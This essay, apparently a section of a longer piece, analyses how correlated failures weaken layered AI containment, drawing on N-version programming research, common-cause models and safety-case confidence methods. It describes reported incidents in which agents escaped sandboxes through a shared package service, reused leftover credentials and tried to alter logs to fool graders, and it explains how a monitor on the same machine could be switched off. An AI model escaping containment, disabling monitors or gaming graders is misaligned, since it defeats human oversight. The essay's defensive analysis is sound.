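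## How much do several barriers reduce the risk?

A laboratory that doubts its sandbox can put a second barrier around it. If each barrier fails in 1 run out of 100, it is tempting to multiply the two figures and conclude that both fail together in 1 run out of 10,000. This is correct only if the failures are independent. The general rule is:

chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed

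If two barriers each fail in 1% of runs, and the second fails in half of the runs that defeat the first, both fail in 1 run out of 200. An evaluator who knows only the two individual rates can't tell where the joint failure rate lies between zero and 1 in 100. If it is 1 in 100, the barriers always fail together and the second adds no protection.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence comes from research on N-version programming, in which several people or teams write separate programs from one specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The idea came from hardware, where identical parts usually wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundancy doesn't automatically bring the same benefit to software, because software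 fails from design mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs written by students at universities in Virginia and California. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each one so that a common test would not filter out common mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

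Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have led to about 126 cases in which at least two programs failed.

How often two programs failed together depended heavily on the pair. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from California, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would probably never have failed on the same input. But program 20 failed on every input that program 8 did, so a system that needed only one of the two to be right would have been no better than program 8 alone. Programs 6 and 22, by contrast, failed together 15 times, close to the 11 expected from multiplying their separate failure rates. Someone who knew only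 the separate failure rates could not have told which pair would fail together more often than expected.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One group of students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the same mistakes as other people.

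Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), objected that the students had followed a casual process and tested too little. They also cited their own experiment, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also said the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. Faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. A NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, also found that failures were not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to the group that reached this conclusion.

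The reply seems convincing on independence, but redundancy still helped in the experiment. On average, a single program failed in 0.07% of cases, and a group of three voting by majority failed in 0.004%. The failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, whereas it would have fallen by a factor of more than 600 if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson also warned that their result might not extend to other applications.

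Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the programs make similar errors. This argument doesn't help with containment, because two failed barriers leave a way out even if the causes were different.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how people develop the programs would probably do little to reduce these shared failures. The question has become practical again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes. Someone could now ask a model for five traffic filters and put them in a row, but filters written by the same model may well share more mistakes than the 27 students' programs did.

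### Why hard cases defeat barriers together

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. For each input, let θ be the chance that a program fails on it when the programmer is chosen at random. Two programmers who never meet may make their mistakes independently on any given input, but θ is higher for difficult inputs than for easy ones. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both programs fail is:

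E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E means the average, and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. The first term on the right is the figure that multiplication gives. Since a variance can't be negative, two such programs fail together more often than that figure unless all inputs are equally difficult.

In Knight and Leveson's data, the second term is far larger than the first. Squaring the average failure rate of 0.0007 gives about 0.5 joint failures per million cases, but their published counts imply that two programs picked at random from the 27 failed together in about 13 per million.

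Suppose that in 98% of runs, neither of two barriers can fail. In the other 2%, perhaps because the agent has a very hard task and plenty of time, each barrier independently fails half the time. Each barrier then fails in 1% of all runs, but both fail in 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% given by multiplying their overall failure rates. An agent that searches for a way out could make this worse by creating the difficult conditions itself. If it did so in every run, both barriers would fail in a quarter of runs.

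When the two barriers are of different kinds, each has its own θ, and a covariance replaces the variance. The covariance is negative when one barrier tends to be strong in the conditions that weaken the other, and the pair then does better than multiplication predicts. This is a good reason to combine unlike barriers, such as a virtual machine and a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. But an evaluator needs evidence about which conditions weaken each one, because two barriers that look very different can both be weak against the same persistent agent.

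### The beta-factor model

Engineers in the nuclear and process industries often use a simpler model. They divide a component's failures into those that affect it alone and common-cause failures, in which one fault or event defeats several components together, such as a flood that disables both of a plant's emergency pumps. Beta (β) is the share of failures that have a common cause. If each of two barriers has a failure probability of p:

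chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 1% and beta is 10%, shared failures defeat both barriers in 1 run per 1,000, and separate failures coincide in another 0.081 runs per 1,000. Both barriers therefore fail in about 1.1 runs per 1,000, about eleven times the rate for independent barriers. The next table uses the same p and assumes that a shared cause defeats every barrier.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two barriers fail | Three barriers fail |
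|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

At a beta of 10%, adding a third barrier hardly reduces the risk. The laboratory would reduce it much more by finding the shared causes of failure, since lowering beta from 10% to 1% cuts the chance that two barriers both fail by more than 80%.

Engineers use plant records to estimate beta, the share of a component's failures that also disable its twin. They can also estimate it by scoring a design on features such as physical separation, different manufacturers and separate maintenance crews. These methods work reasonably well for pumps and valves, because plants have many similar ones and have recorded their failures for decades. Sandboxes have no comparable record, because developers usually fix a flaw after the first known breach, every laboratory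 arranges its barriers differently, and few failures become public.

Knight and Leveson's counts suggest an average beta of about 2% (13 joint failures per million against 700 single ones), but program 8 shared all of its failures with program 20 and none with several others. An average from other software is therefore a poor guide to a particular pair of barriers. An evaluator who uses the model should calculate the result for several values of beta and present none of them as a measurement.

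Testing the two barriers together avoids the need for beta but requires many more runs. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 1% on one barrier's failure rate. Showing with the same confidence that two barriers together fail less than once in 10,000 runs takes 30,000 such runs. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates aircraft need. They also think the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

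### Shared parts in a sandbox

Barriers that look separate often depend on the same password, service or person. Last summer, for example, OpenAI's containers depended on a shared login. Credentials can also connect runs that happen at different times. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents in a separate evaluation used material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage to regain administrator access to the service.

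An intermediary with wide access can defeat several barriers at once. OpenAI's package service got agents past both the sandbox and the network controls, which had to let it through so it could fetch packages. For this kind of failure, beta is close to 100%, however strong the other two barriers are. Evaluators can reduce this risk by giving the intermediary only the access it needs, for example by copying approved packages to it in advance and removing its live connection.

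A monitor that runs on the machine it watches has a similar weakness. It may detect nearly everything until an agent takes control of the machine, but the agent can then switch the monitor off. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, mostly to fool automated graders. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors used. This suggests that the agents could not alter those logs, although a successful attempt would also have been harder to observe.

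Detection also has to lead to a stop. In OpenAI's September incident, the monitor raised an alert quickly, but Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the automatic stop failed and that staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. By November, OpenAI had a control that could halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't rely on each workload to shut itself down.

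A monitoring system with several layers may not provide several barriers. In OpenAI's system, each stage passes suspicious cases to the next. If the first stage catches 95% of escapes, and the second and third each pass on 90% of those they receive, only 77% of escapes are reported to a person. If every stage instead checked all cases at those same rates and could alert a person by itself, 99.95% would be reported, provided the stages' misses were independent.

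OpenAI has partly dealt with this. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the later stages also review a random 5% of the activity that the first stage considers harmless, and that frontier training runs skip the first stage. The sample also gives an estimate of how much the first stage misses. If reviewers find three real problems in the 5%, the first stage has probably let through about 60, plus any that the reviewers would miss.

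A shared supplier can make barriers at different companies fail together, as happened when Irregular's test environments gave several laboratories' models internet access. Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies here too, with the supplier's quality in place of the input's difficulty. Suppose a supplier has an 80% chance of being careful and a 20% chance of being careless. Each barrier it builds has a 2% chance of a serious flaw if it is careful and a 42% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance for any one barrier is 10%. The chance that two barriers from this supplier are both flawed is 3.6%, compared with 1% if they came from two unrelated suppliers with the same chance of being careless.

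AI models may become a part that several barriers share. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) said the company expected models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This could improve every barrier. But if one family of models writes the filters, monitors the agents and red-teams the result, a flaw that those models can't recognize could get past all three safeguards.

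### OpenAI's case for independent layers

OpenAI concluded from the July incident that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. In its August report, the company calls for several independent controls for each security objective, so that agents would have to defeat them all. In the new design, OpenAI assumes that an agent may already have taken over a workload, service or machine. High-risk code runs inside virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and a separate set across the cluster. Further controls are meant to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

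In the August announcement, OpenAI also says it designed the controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not be enough to gain unauthorized internet access, a claim evaluators can test. It also removed vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that stay in force when nobody is using them. Both changes should lower beta, which repairing individual flaws often doesn't do.

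In the September incident, one misconfiguration gave a model limited internet access, which is evidence that the network controls were not independent. Diario TI reports that OpenAI responded by adding blocks at two independent layers. The monitoring worked even though the network barrier had failed, which is mildly encouraging, but a single case can't show how often that would happen.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that the instructions and software surrounding its models in its coding product cut attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of their previous rate. Multiplying that reduction by the sandbox's failure probability would be a mistake, because a model may be most persistent in the runs where it attacks despite its instructions, and a persistent model is also more likely to escape the sandbox.

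More layers can also introduce new weaknesses. According to Diario TI, the offline training environment still has some outside connections because staff need them to run and monitor the experiments. Somebody has to protect each of those connections.

The August report describes the layers as independent but gives no figure for how often they fail together. Red-teaming that autumn showed that individual layers, including the virtual machines, could fail. To judge the layers together, an outsider would need to know how many of the agents that escaped a virtual machine were then stopped by something else. That figure would fit in the documentation that OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to produce before continuing a frontier training run, though OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration for now.

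### Testing the other barriers when one has failed

Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for ways their backups could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the backups different. Evaluators can do the same by assuming that one part has failed and checking which barriers still hold. The table describes an imaginary setup with three barriers, in which the monitor runs on the same machine as the sandbox.

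| Part that the agent is assumed to control | Sandbox | Firewall | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine running the sandbox | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Package service | Bypassed | Bypassed | Holds |
| Administrator's password | Fails | Fails | Fails |

These three barriers provide no more protection against a stolen administrator's password than one would. Moving the monitor to another machine would fix the problem in the first row but not the one in the last, unless the monitor also had a separate administrator account.

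After working through the list on paper, evaluators can run the same tests on an isolated copy of the system. They place an agent where it would be after defeating the first barrier, with all the access and credentials it would have gained, and see whether the remaining barriers stop it. Switching off the first barrier is a less demanding test, because an agent that has defeated it may also control the machine on which the next barrier runs.

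This kind of test also needs far fewer runs. Suppose the first barrier holds in 300 runs, and the second stops the agent in 300 further runs that start with the first defeated. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on each barrier's failure rate. The evaluator can multiply these bounds to get 1 in 10,000 without assuming independence, because the second barrier was tested in runs where the first had already failed. This takes 600 runs instead of 30,000, although the confidence that both bounds hold may be as low as 90%.

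The result is valid only if the second set of runs resembles those in which the first barrier would fail. In the earlier example, where 2% of runs were difficult, an evaluator who removed the first barrier from ordinary runs would see the second fail 1% of the time, even though it fails half the time in runs that defeat the first. It is therefore better to start from actual breaches. When a red team gets out of a sandbox, evaluators can save the attack, repeat it on the copy and let the agent continue from there. If nobody has defeated the first barrier, they can use the strongest model and the hardest tasks available, but they should treat a good result as optimistic.

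OpenAI's replay of the July attack came close to this approach, because it tested the new monitoring on agents that had escaped. Its main limitations are that it covered only one incident and that recorded agents can't change their behavior to avoid the monitor.

The same method works for the response to an alert. Evaluators can hold a drill with the automatic stop disabled, or without the person who usually handles such alerts, and time how long it takes to end the run. If the new monitoring had been running in July, OpenAI could have taken two and a half hours to respond, as it did in September, and still had time to prevent the Hugging Face breach. But a faster agent could do its damage within that time.

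## What if the reasoning behind the estimate is wrong?

An evaluator who has tested two barriers and multiplied the bounds on their failure rates may report that both will fail together in at most 1 in 10,000 runs. That figure depends on the test runs resembling real breaches, staff noticing every failure, and the arithmetic being correct. If one of these assumptions is false, the true rate could be very different, and the evaluator could not tell from the figure.

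Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, analyzed this problem for disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. A risk report can only give the probability of the disaster if the report's own argument is sound. Its readers want to know the probability of the disaster, which also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

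P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose evaluators calculate a 1 in a million chance of a breach during a campaign. They think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed. If it is flawed, they put the chance of a breach at 1 in 10. The first term is about 1 in a million and the second is 1 in 10,000, so the total is just over 1 in 10,000, about 100 times the calculated risk.

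Almost all of this total comes from the second term. A more refined calculation that lowered the calculated risk to 1 in a billion would reduce the total by only 1%, but halving the chance of a flaw in the argument would reduce it by almost half.

### How often arguments fail

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research on a database of biomedical papers, in which journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Since journals don't retract every paper with a serious flaw, even that range may be too low.

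People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases, despite the obvious reasons to be careful. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes. Neither figure measures how often a risk assessment reaches the wrong conclusion, and many of the errors were probably harmless. But these error rates make it hard to believe that a long argument has only a one in a million chance of containing a serious mistake.

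Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was a failure of the model. Its designers were leading scientists who knew that a mistake could kill people. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the energy from lithium-7, which turned out to be most of the total. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

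Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the planet from inside. As an example of a failure of calculation, Ord and colleagues give a standard search routine in the Java programming language. It had a bug that appeared only with very large lists and that nobody found for nine years.

A containment argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. Evaluators might assume that programs in separate virtual machines can't affect each other, but OpenAI's red-team agents communicated through the side effects of sharing a processor. Their model might be incomplete, as OpenAI's was when it overlooked the package service as a path between containers. Or a script might count crashed runs as clean ones. If evaluators are 99% sure of the theory, 90% sure of the model if the theory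 is right, and 99% sure of the calculation, they should be about 88% sure of the whole argument. The chance of a flaw is then about 12%, which is 120 times the figure in the first example.

### Choosing the two unknown numbers

The formula needs the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of disaster if it is. The next table shows how much the total depends on them when the calculated risk is 1 in a million.

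| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total if a flaw means a 1 in 1,000 risk | Total if it means a 1 in 10 risk | Total if it means certain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 999 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 999 | 1 in 100 |

The chance of disaster given a flaw is usually harder to estimate, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although people could only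 observe a world that had survived. Their corrected estimate was lower, at below 1 in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues then considered the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment and that its safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. Since the disaster would kill everyone, the probability of it happening if the argument were flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overconfident to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument.

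A very small calculated risk doesn't protect against an error in the reasoning behind it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had worked on a particle collider's safety spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. At that level, the risk if the reasoning is right is effectively zero, so the overall estimate depends entirely on how likely the reasoning is to be wrong and what would happen if it were.

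For containment, evaluators can get some evidence about the second number. They can break one assumption of their argument on an isolated copy of the sandbox, for example by opening a connection that should be closed, and count how often an agent gets out. Nobody could run such a test for a collider. But the escape rate may well be higher than 1 in 10, because an agent with an unsolvable task might look for a way to exploit the mistake, whereas nothing in a collider would do that if a physicist's argument about black holes were flawed.

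### Objections to the argument

When the calculated risk is close to zero, a flaw in the argument could mean that the real risk is much higher but only slightly lower, so it makes sense to adjust the estimate only upwards. For a moderate risk the adjustment hardly matters, since it might change 10% to 10.001%.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of work can remove all doubt about an argument, but point out that an independent second argument reduces it. The CERN safety analysis gave three reasons not to worry about black holes. They should decay almost at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. Even stable, neutral black holes would either take longer to consume the Earth than it will naturally last, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still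 see. Evaluators can also give more than one argument that a sandbox blocks a hazard, although two arguments from the same team probably share some assumptions.

Critics have also complained that the argument would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. The risks don't cancel out in a dangerous test, because running an agent in a leaky sandbox is plainly more likely to cause a breach than leaving it switched off.

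The argument also applies to doubts about the argument itself. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that the approach is mistaken and that the calculated 1 in a million is the right estimate. The remaining 10% chance that the approach is right still raises the overall risk to about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the calculated figure.

### A bound that assumes the worst

Evaluators who can't estimate what the risk would be if their reasoning were flawed can assume the worst and set it to 1. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues studied what follows when an expert can give only a claim about the failure probability and a level of confidence in that claim, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

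Suppose an evaluator is 99% sure that a barrier's failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 per run. They have no view on where the probability lies within that range, or on how high it might be if they are wrong. Their estimate of the chance of failure on the next run is the average of the failure probabilities they consider possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

1. The 99% adds most to the average if the failure probability is exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest value that the claim allows. It then adds 0.99 × 0.0001, or 0.0099%.
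2. The remaining 1% adds most if the barrier is certain to fail. It then adds 0.01 × 1, or 1%.
3. The chance of failure on the next run can therefore be as high as 1.0099%, or about 1 in 99.

In general, if x is the doubt about the claim and y is the claimed limit:

chance of failure on the next run ≤ x + y − xy

Engineers sometimes allow for doubt informally. If they are 99% sure that a risk is 1 in 10,000, they might claim a risk of 1 in 1,000 to be safe. The bound shows that this allowance can be too small, because the 1% doubt alone could add a risk of 1 in 100, ten times what they claimed. For the 1 in 1,000 claim to hold in the worst case, they would have to be about 99.91% sure of the 1 in 10,000 figure.

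A stronger safety claim can also produce a worse bound. If an evaluator is 95% sure that a sandbox has no way out, the worst-case chance of a breach on the next run is 5%. If the evaluator is instead 99% sure that the chance of a breach is at most 1 in 10,000, the worst case is about 1%.

In the worst case, this 1% is the chance that the barrier always fails, and more runs don't increase it. The chance of at least one breach in 1,000 runs is then about 10.4%. Most of this comes from the 99% chance that the barrier meets the claim, because even then it has a 9.5% chance of at least one breach. People can easily mistake the 1% for a separate risk on every run, which would make a breach almost certain over 1,000 runs.

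### Adding clean runs

A barrier that was certain to fail would have failed on its first use. Conservative Bayesian inference takes account of this by combining the partial belief with a record of clean runs. For each length of record, it finds the beliefs that fit what the evaluator has said and give the highest chance of failure on the next run.

The most damaging failure probability lies between the extremes, because a flaw that shows up in nearly every run would be very harmful but would probably have appeared already, while one that rarely shows up could easily have stayed hidden but adds little risk. The next table starts from 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, and its middle column gives the failure probability that does the most damage when assigned to the remaining 1%.

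| Clean runs | Most damaging failure probability | Worst-case chance of failure on the next run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 in 99 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 380 |
| 10 | 9% | 1 in 2,200 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 7,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.11% | 1 in 9,600 |

The first few clean runs help most, because they rule out barriers that fail nearly every time. But no number of clean runs can push the worst-case failure probability below 1 in 10,000. The evaluator said only that the probability was at most 1 in 10,000, so it could always be exactly that.

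To get a lower figure, the evaluator has to believe more about the barrier. Suppose they are instead 80% sure that it has no flaw, and have no view about how bad a flaw would be. After 1,000 clean runs, the worst-case chance of failure on the next run is about 1 in 11,800, and after 10,000 it is about 1 in 118,000. This time the bound keeps falling as the record grows, but it depends on having a good reason for the 80%. Both calculations also need the same assumptions as the rule of three.

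### Getting a probability out of a safety case

The bound takes the evaluator's confidence as given. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, tries to derive that confidence from the safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a template for arguing that an AI model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. A containment argument allows for the model having such abilities and relies on a barrier to stop it from using them, but evaluators can assess their confidence in the argument in the same way.

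Evaluators begin by splitting the main claim into parts. In the template, the claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk has two parts. One is that the model would not make attackers significantly better at conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The other is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Evaluators keep splitting such claims until each part is simple enough to support directly. They also check that the main claim follows from the parts, because otherwise it could be false even if every part were true.

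Evaluators next look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case. For a sandbox, one defeater might be that staff have added machines since the inspection. Evaluators record each defeater next to the claim it challenges and investigate it. If it is right, they change the system or the argument, and if it is wrong, they record why so that later reviewers don't have to start again. They may also accept a doubt as a residual risk if they can justify leaving it unresolved. Barrett and colleagues want people from outside the company to join the search with the explicit goal of finding flaws, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

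Some claims are about future events, so evaluators have to judge how likely they are. In the usual Delphi method, several experts give separate estimates, see each other's reasoning, and can then revise. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with language models, partly so that others could reproduce the result. This makes the estimates easier to check but not necessarily accurate, and models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

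Evaluators then combine the probabilities. One method adds up the doubts about all the parts and subtracts the total from 100%. This gives a safe minimum whether or not the doubts are related. The other multiplies the probabilities, which assumes independence. For an argument with seven parts, all of which must be true, the two methods give similar results only when confidence in each part is high:

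| Confidence in each of seven parts | Overall, by adding doubts | Overall, by multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 48% |
| 95% | 65% | 70% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in a small, seven-component fragment of the cyber case required 99.3% confidence in each component. They expect this to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgments about the future, and harder still for a complete case. A case with 70 components would need about 99.93% confidence in each to reach the same overall confidence.

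Their result applies to arguments in which every part is essential. Two different arguments for the same claim would help, as they did at CERN. Evaluators could also argue for a weaker claim, such as a limit on the chance of a breach, which would require less from each part of the argument.

When there are too many doubts to investigate at once, Barrett and colleagues rank them by how much each could lower confidence in the main claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. An evaluator might therefore check a forgotten network setting in ten minutes before spending a month on a more serious but less likely flaw in the virtual machine.

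Barrett and colleagues say that credible numbers are hard to get even after all this work. They still think the process improves a safety case, and they would like to see standard guidelines. Cars and aircraft have standards for how much safety work a given level of risk requires, while AI developers have to decide for themselves.

### The case against such numbers

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods for calculating confidence in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They found little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. The methods' inventors usually demonstrated them on an example where the answer looked plausible, without running a controlled experiment or comparing the results with history. Graydon and Holloway showed that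 the methods could also give implausible answers. They concluded that nobody should recommend using such numbers to decide whether a critical system is ready until the methods have been validated further.

Suppose an evaluator divides a containment argument into seven parts, is 95% sure of each, and calculates 70% confidence overall. A colleague with the same evidence writes the argument as a single claim and is 95% sure of it. The 25-point difference comes entirely from how they wrote the argument. They can't both be right, but the calculation doesn't show which of them is wrong.

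*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a different criticism, that AI safety researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the engineering practice behind it. In aerospace, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and flight tests are only one part of the evidence. AI safety cases are mostly arguments that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong. The paper does not object to numerical estimates as such, since it lists confidence assessment among the normal features of a safety case.

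They also criticize the cyber template that Barrett and colleagues used because it supports the claim about new kinds of attack directly with evidence, without an argument for why that evidence is enough. An evaluator could still assign 99.3% to that claim, and nobody could tell from the total that a step was missing. The logical checks in Assurance 2.0 should catch such a gap, but only if someone does them before the arithmetic.

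Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made. They see a similar worry in the work of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that a proper safety case would involve collecting evidence throughout development. For OpenAI's package service, for example, this would have meant justifying the shared login and the live internet connection when engineers first designed them.

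### Replies to the critics

Someone has to decide whether to run the test, even if no good numbers exist. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI risk with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers had no large statistical trials behind them when they warned against the launch. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, and people have to derive them from experts' qualitative judgments. If doing nothing also has consequences, nobody can avoid using such rough estimates. Littlewood and Strigini made a related point about software, that people can't decide which practices are safe without some estimate of how often accidents will follow.

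This reply supports using rough numbers but not trusting them to the nearest percent. It also doesn't answer Graydon and Holloway's main objection, because having to decide doesn't make an untested method reliable. To validate the method, evaluators would have to record their confidence in many containment claims and later find out which were true.

Until then, the numbers seem more useful for finding weak arguments than for approving strong ones. If a team is 95% sure of each of seven essential parts, it can't consistently claim 99% overall, because the whole argument can't be more certain than any one part. Even a claim of 90% would need an explanation of why the doubts overlap so much, since independent doubts would give about 70%. A high total deserves less trust than a low one, since it may be high only because the team left something out. A decision-maker should read the list of unresolved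 doubts before the total.

### What OpenAI asks of a safety case for training

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they don't cover the deployment of finished models inside or outside the company. Because they apply during training, the guidelines partly address the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers leave the argument until deployment, although an engineer would want a single case covering both training and deployment.

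The documentation has to cover how training affects the model's behavior, how the sandbox contains the model, and how monitors watch it. For containment, OpenAI recommends repeated red-teaming with versions of the model saved during the training run, which helps evaluators avoid relying on old evidence about weaker models. The red team also has to attack every service the model could touch, including any store of saved web pages. Records of what agents did must go into storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

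According to 卜淑情's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another employee then looks for holes in the case, assesses the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Ord and colleagues recommended much the same thing in 2008, with one team of experts assessing the risk and another trying to demonstrate it. The dissent report is the part of OpenAI's process that most directly addresses the chance that the argument is wrong, but a colleague may share many of the training team's assumptions.

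The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the case's contents. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing all affected training if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new vulnerability. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

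Neither news report mentions a maximum acceptable chance of a breach or a minimum level of confidence in the safety case. The guidelines call for monitoring with "high recall", meaning that it catches most real problems, but the reports give no figure for that either. OpenAI has set numerical targets for response times. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. A team could meet both targets with a monitor that missed half of all escapes.

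Leaving the probabilities out is understandable, because no one can estimate them well. OpenAI says new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability, which makes it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. But if two leaders disagree about whether to veto a run, they may not know whether they disagree about the chance of a breach or about how much risk is acceptable. Asking the training team and the dissenter for separate numerical ranges would at least show which.

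Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks carrying out the full list would leave the industry far ahead of where it was. But in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he says it would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about relying on a list of risks. That worry is reasonable, because a case can address every listed risk and still fail because of one nobody thought of, as the designers of Castle Bravo found.

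By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from there to public release. OpenAI intends the assessments by its four outside evaluators to complement these safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also by Mowshowitz, lists four claims that Apollo Research will assess over four months:

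- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions
- strong tests and red-teaming don't make it do so
- it has not tried to do so during internal use
- its reasoning would give it away if it did

Multiplying the probabilities of these claims would be a mistake because the claims are not independent. If a model can subvert its developers without revealing this in its reasoning, evaluators may have missed attempts during testing and internal use, so they should also become less confident in their claims about what happened there.

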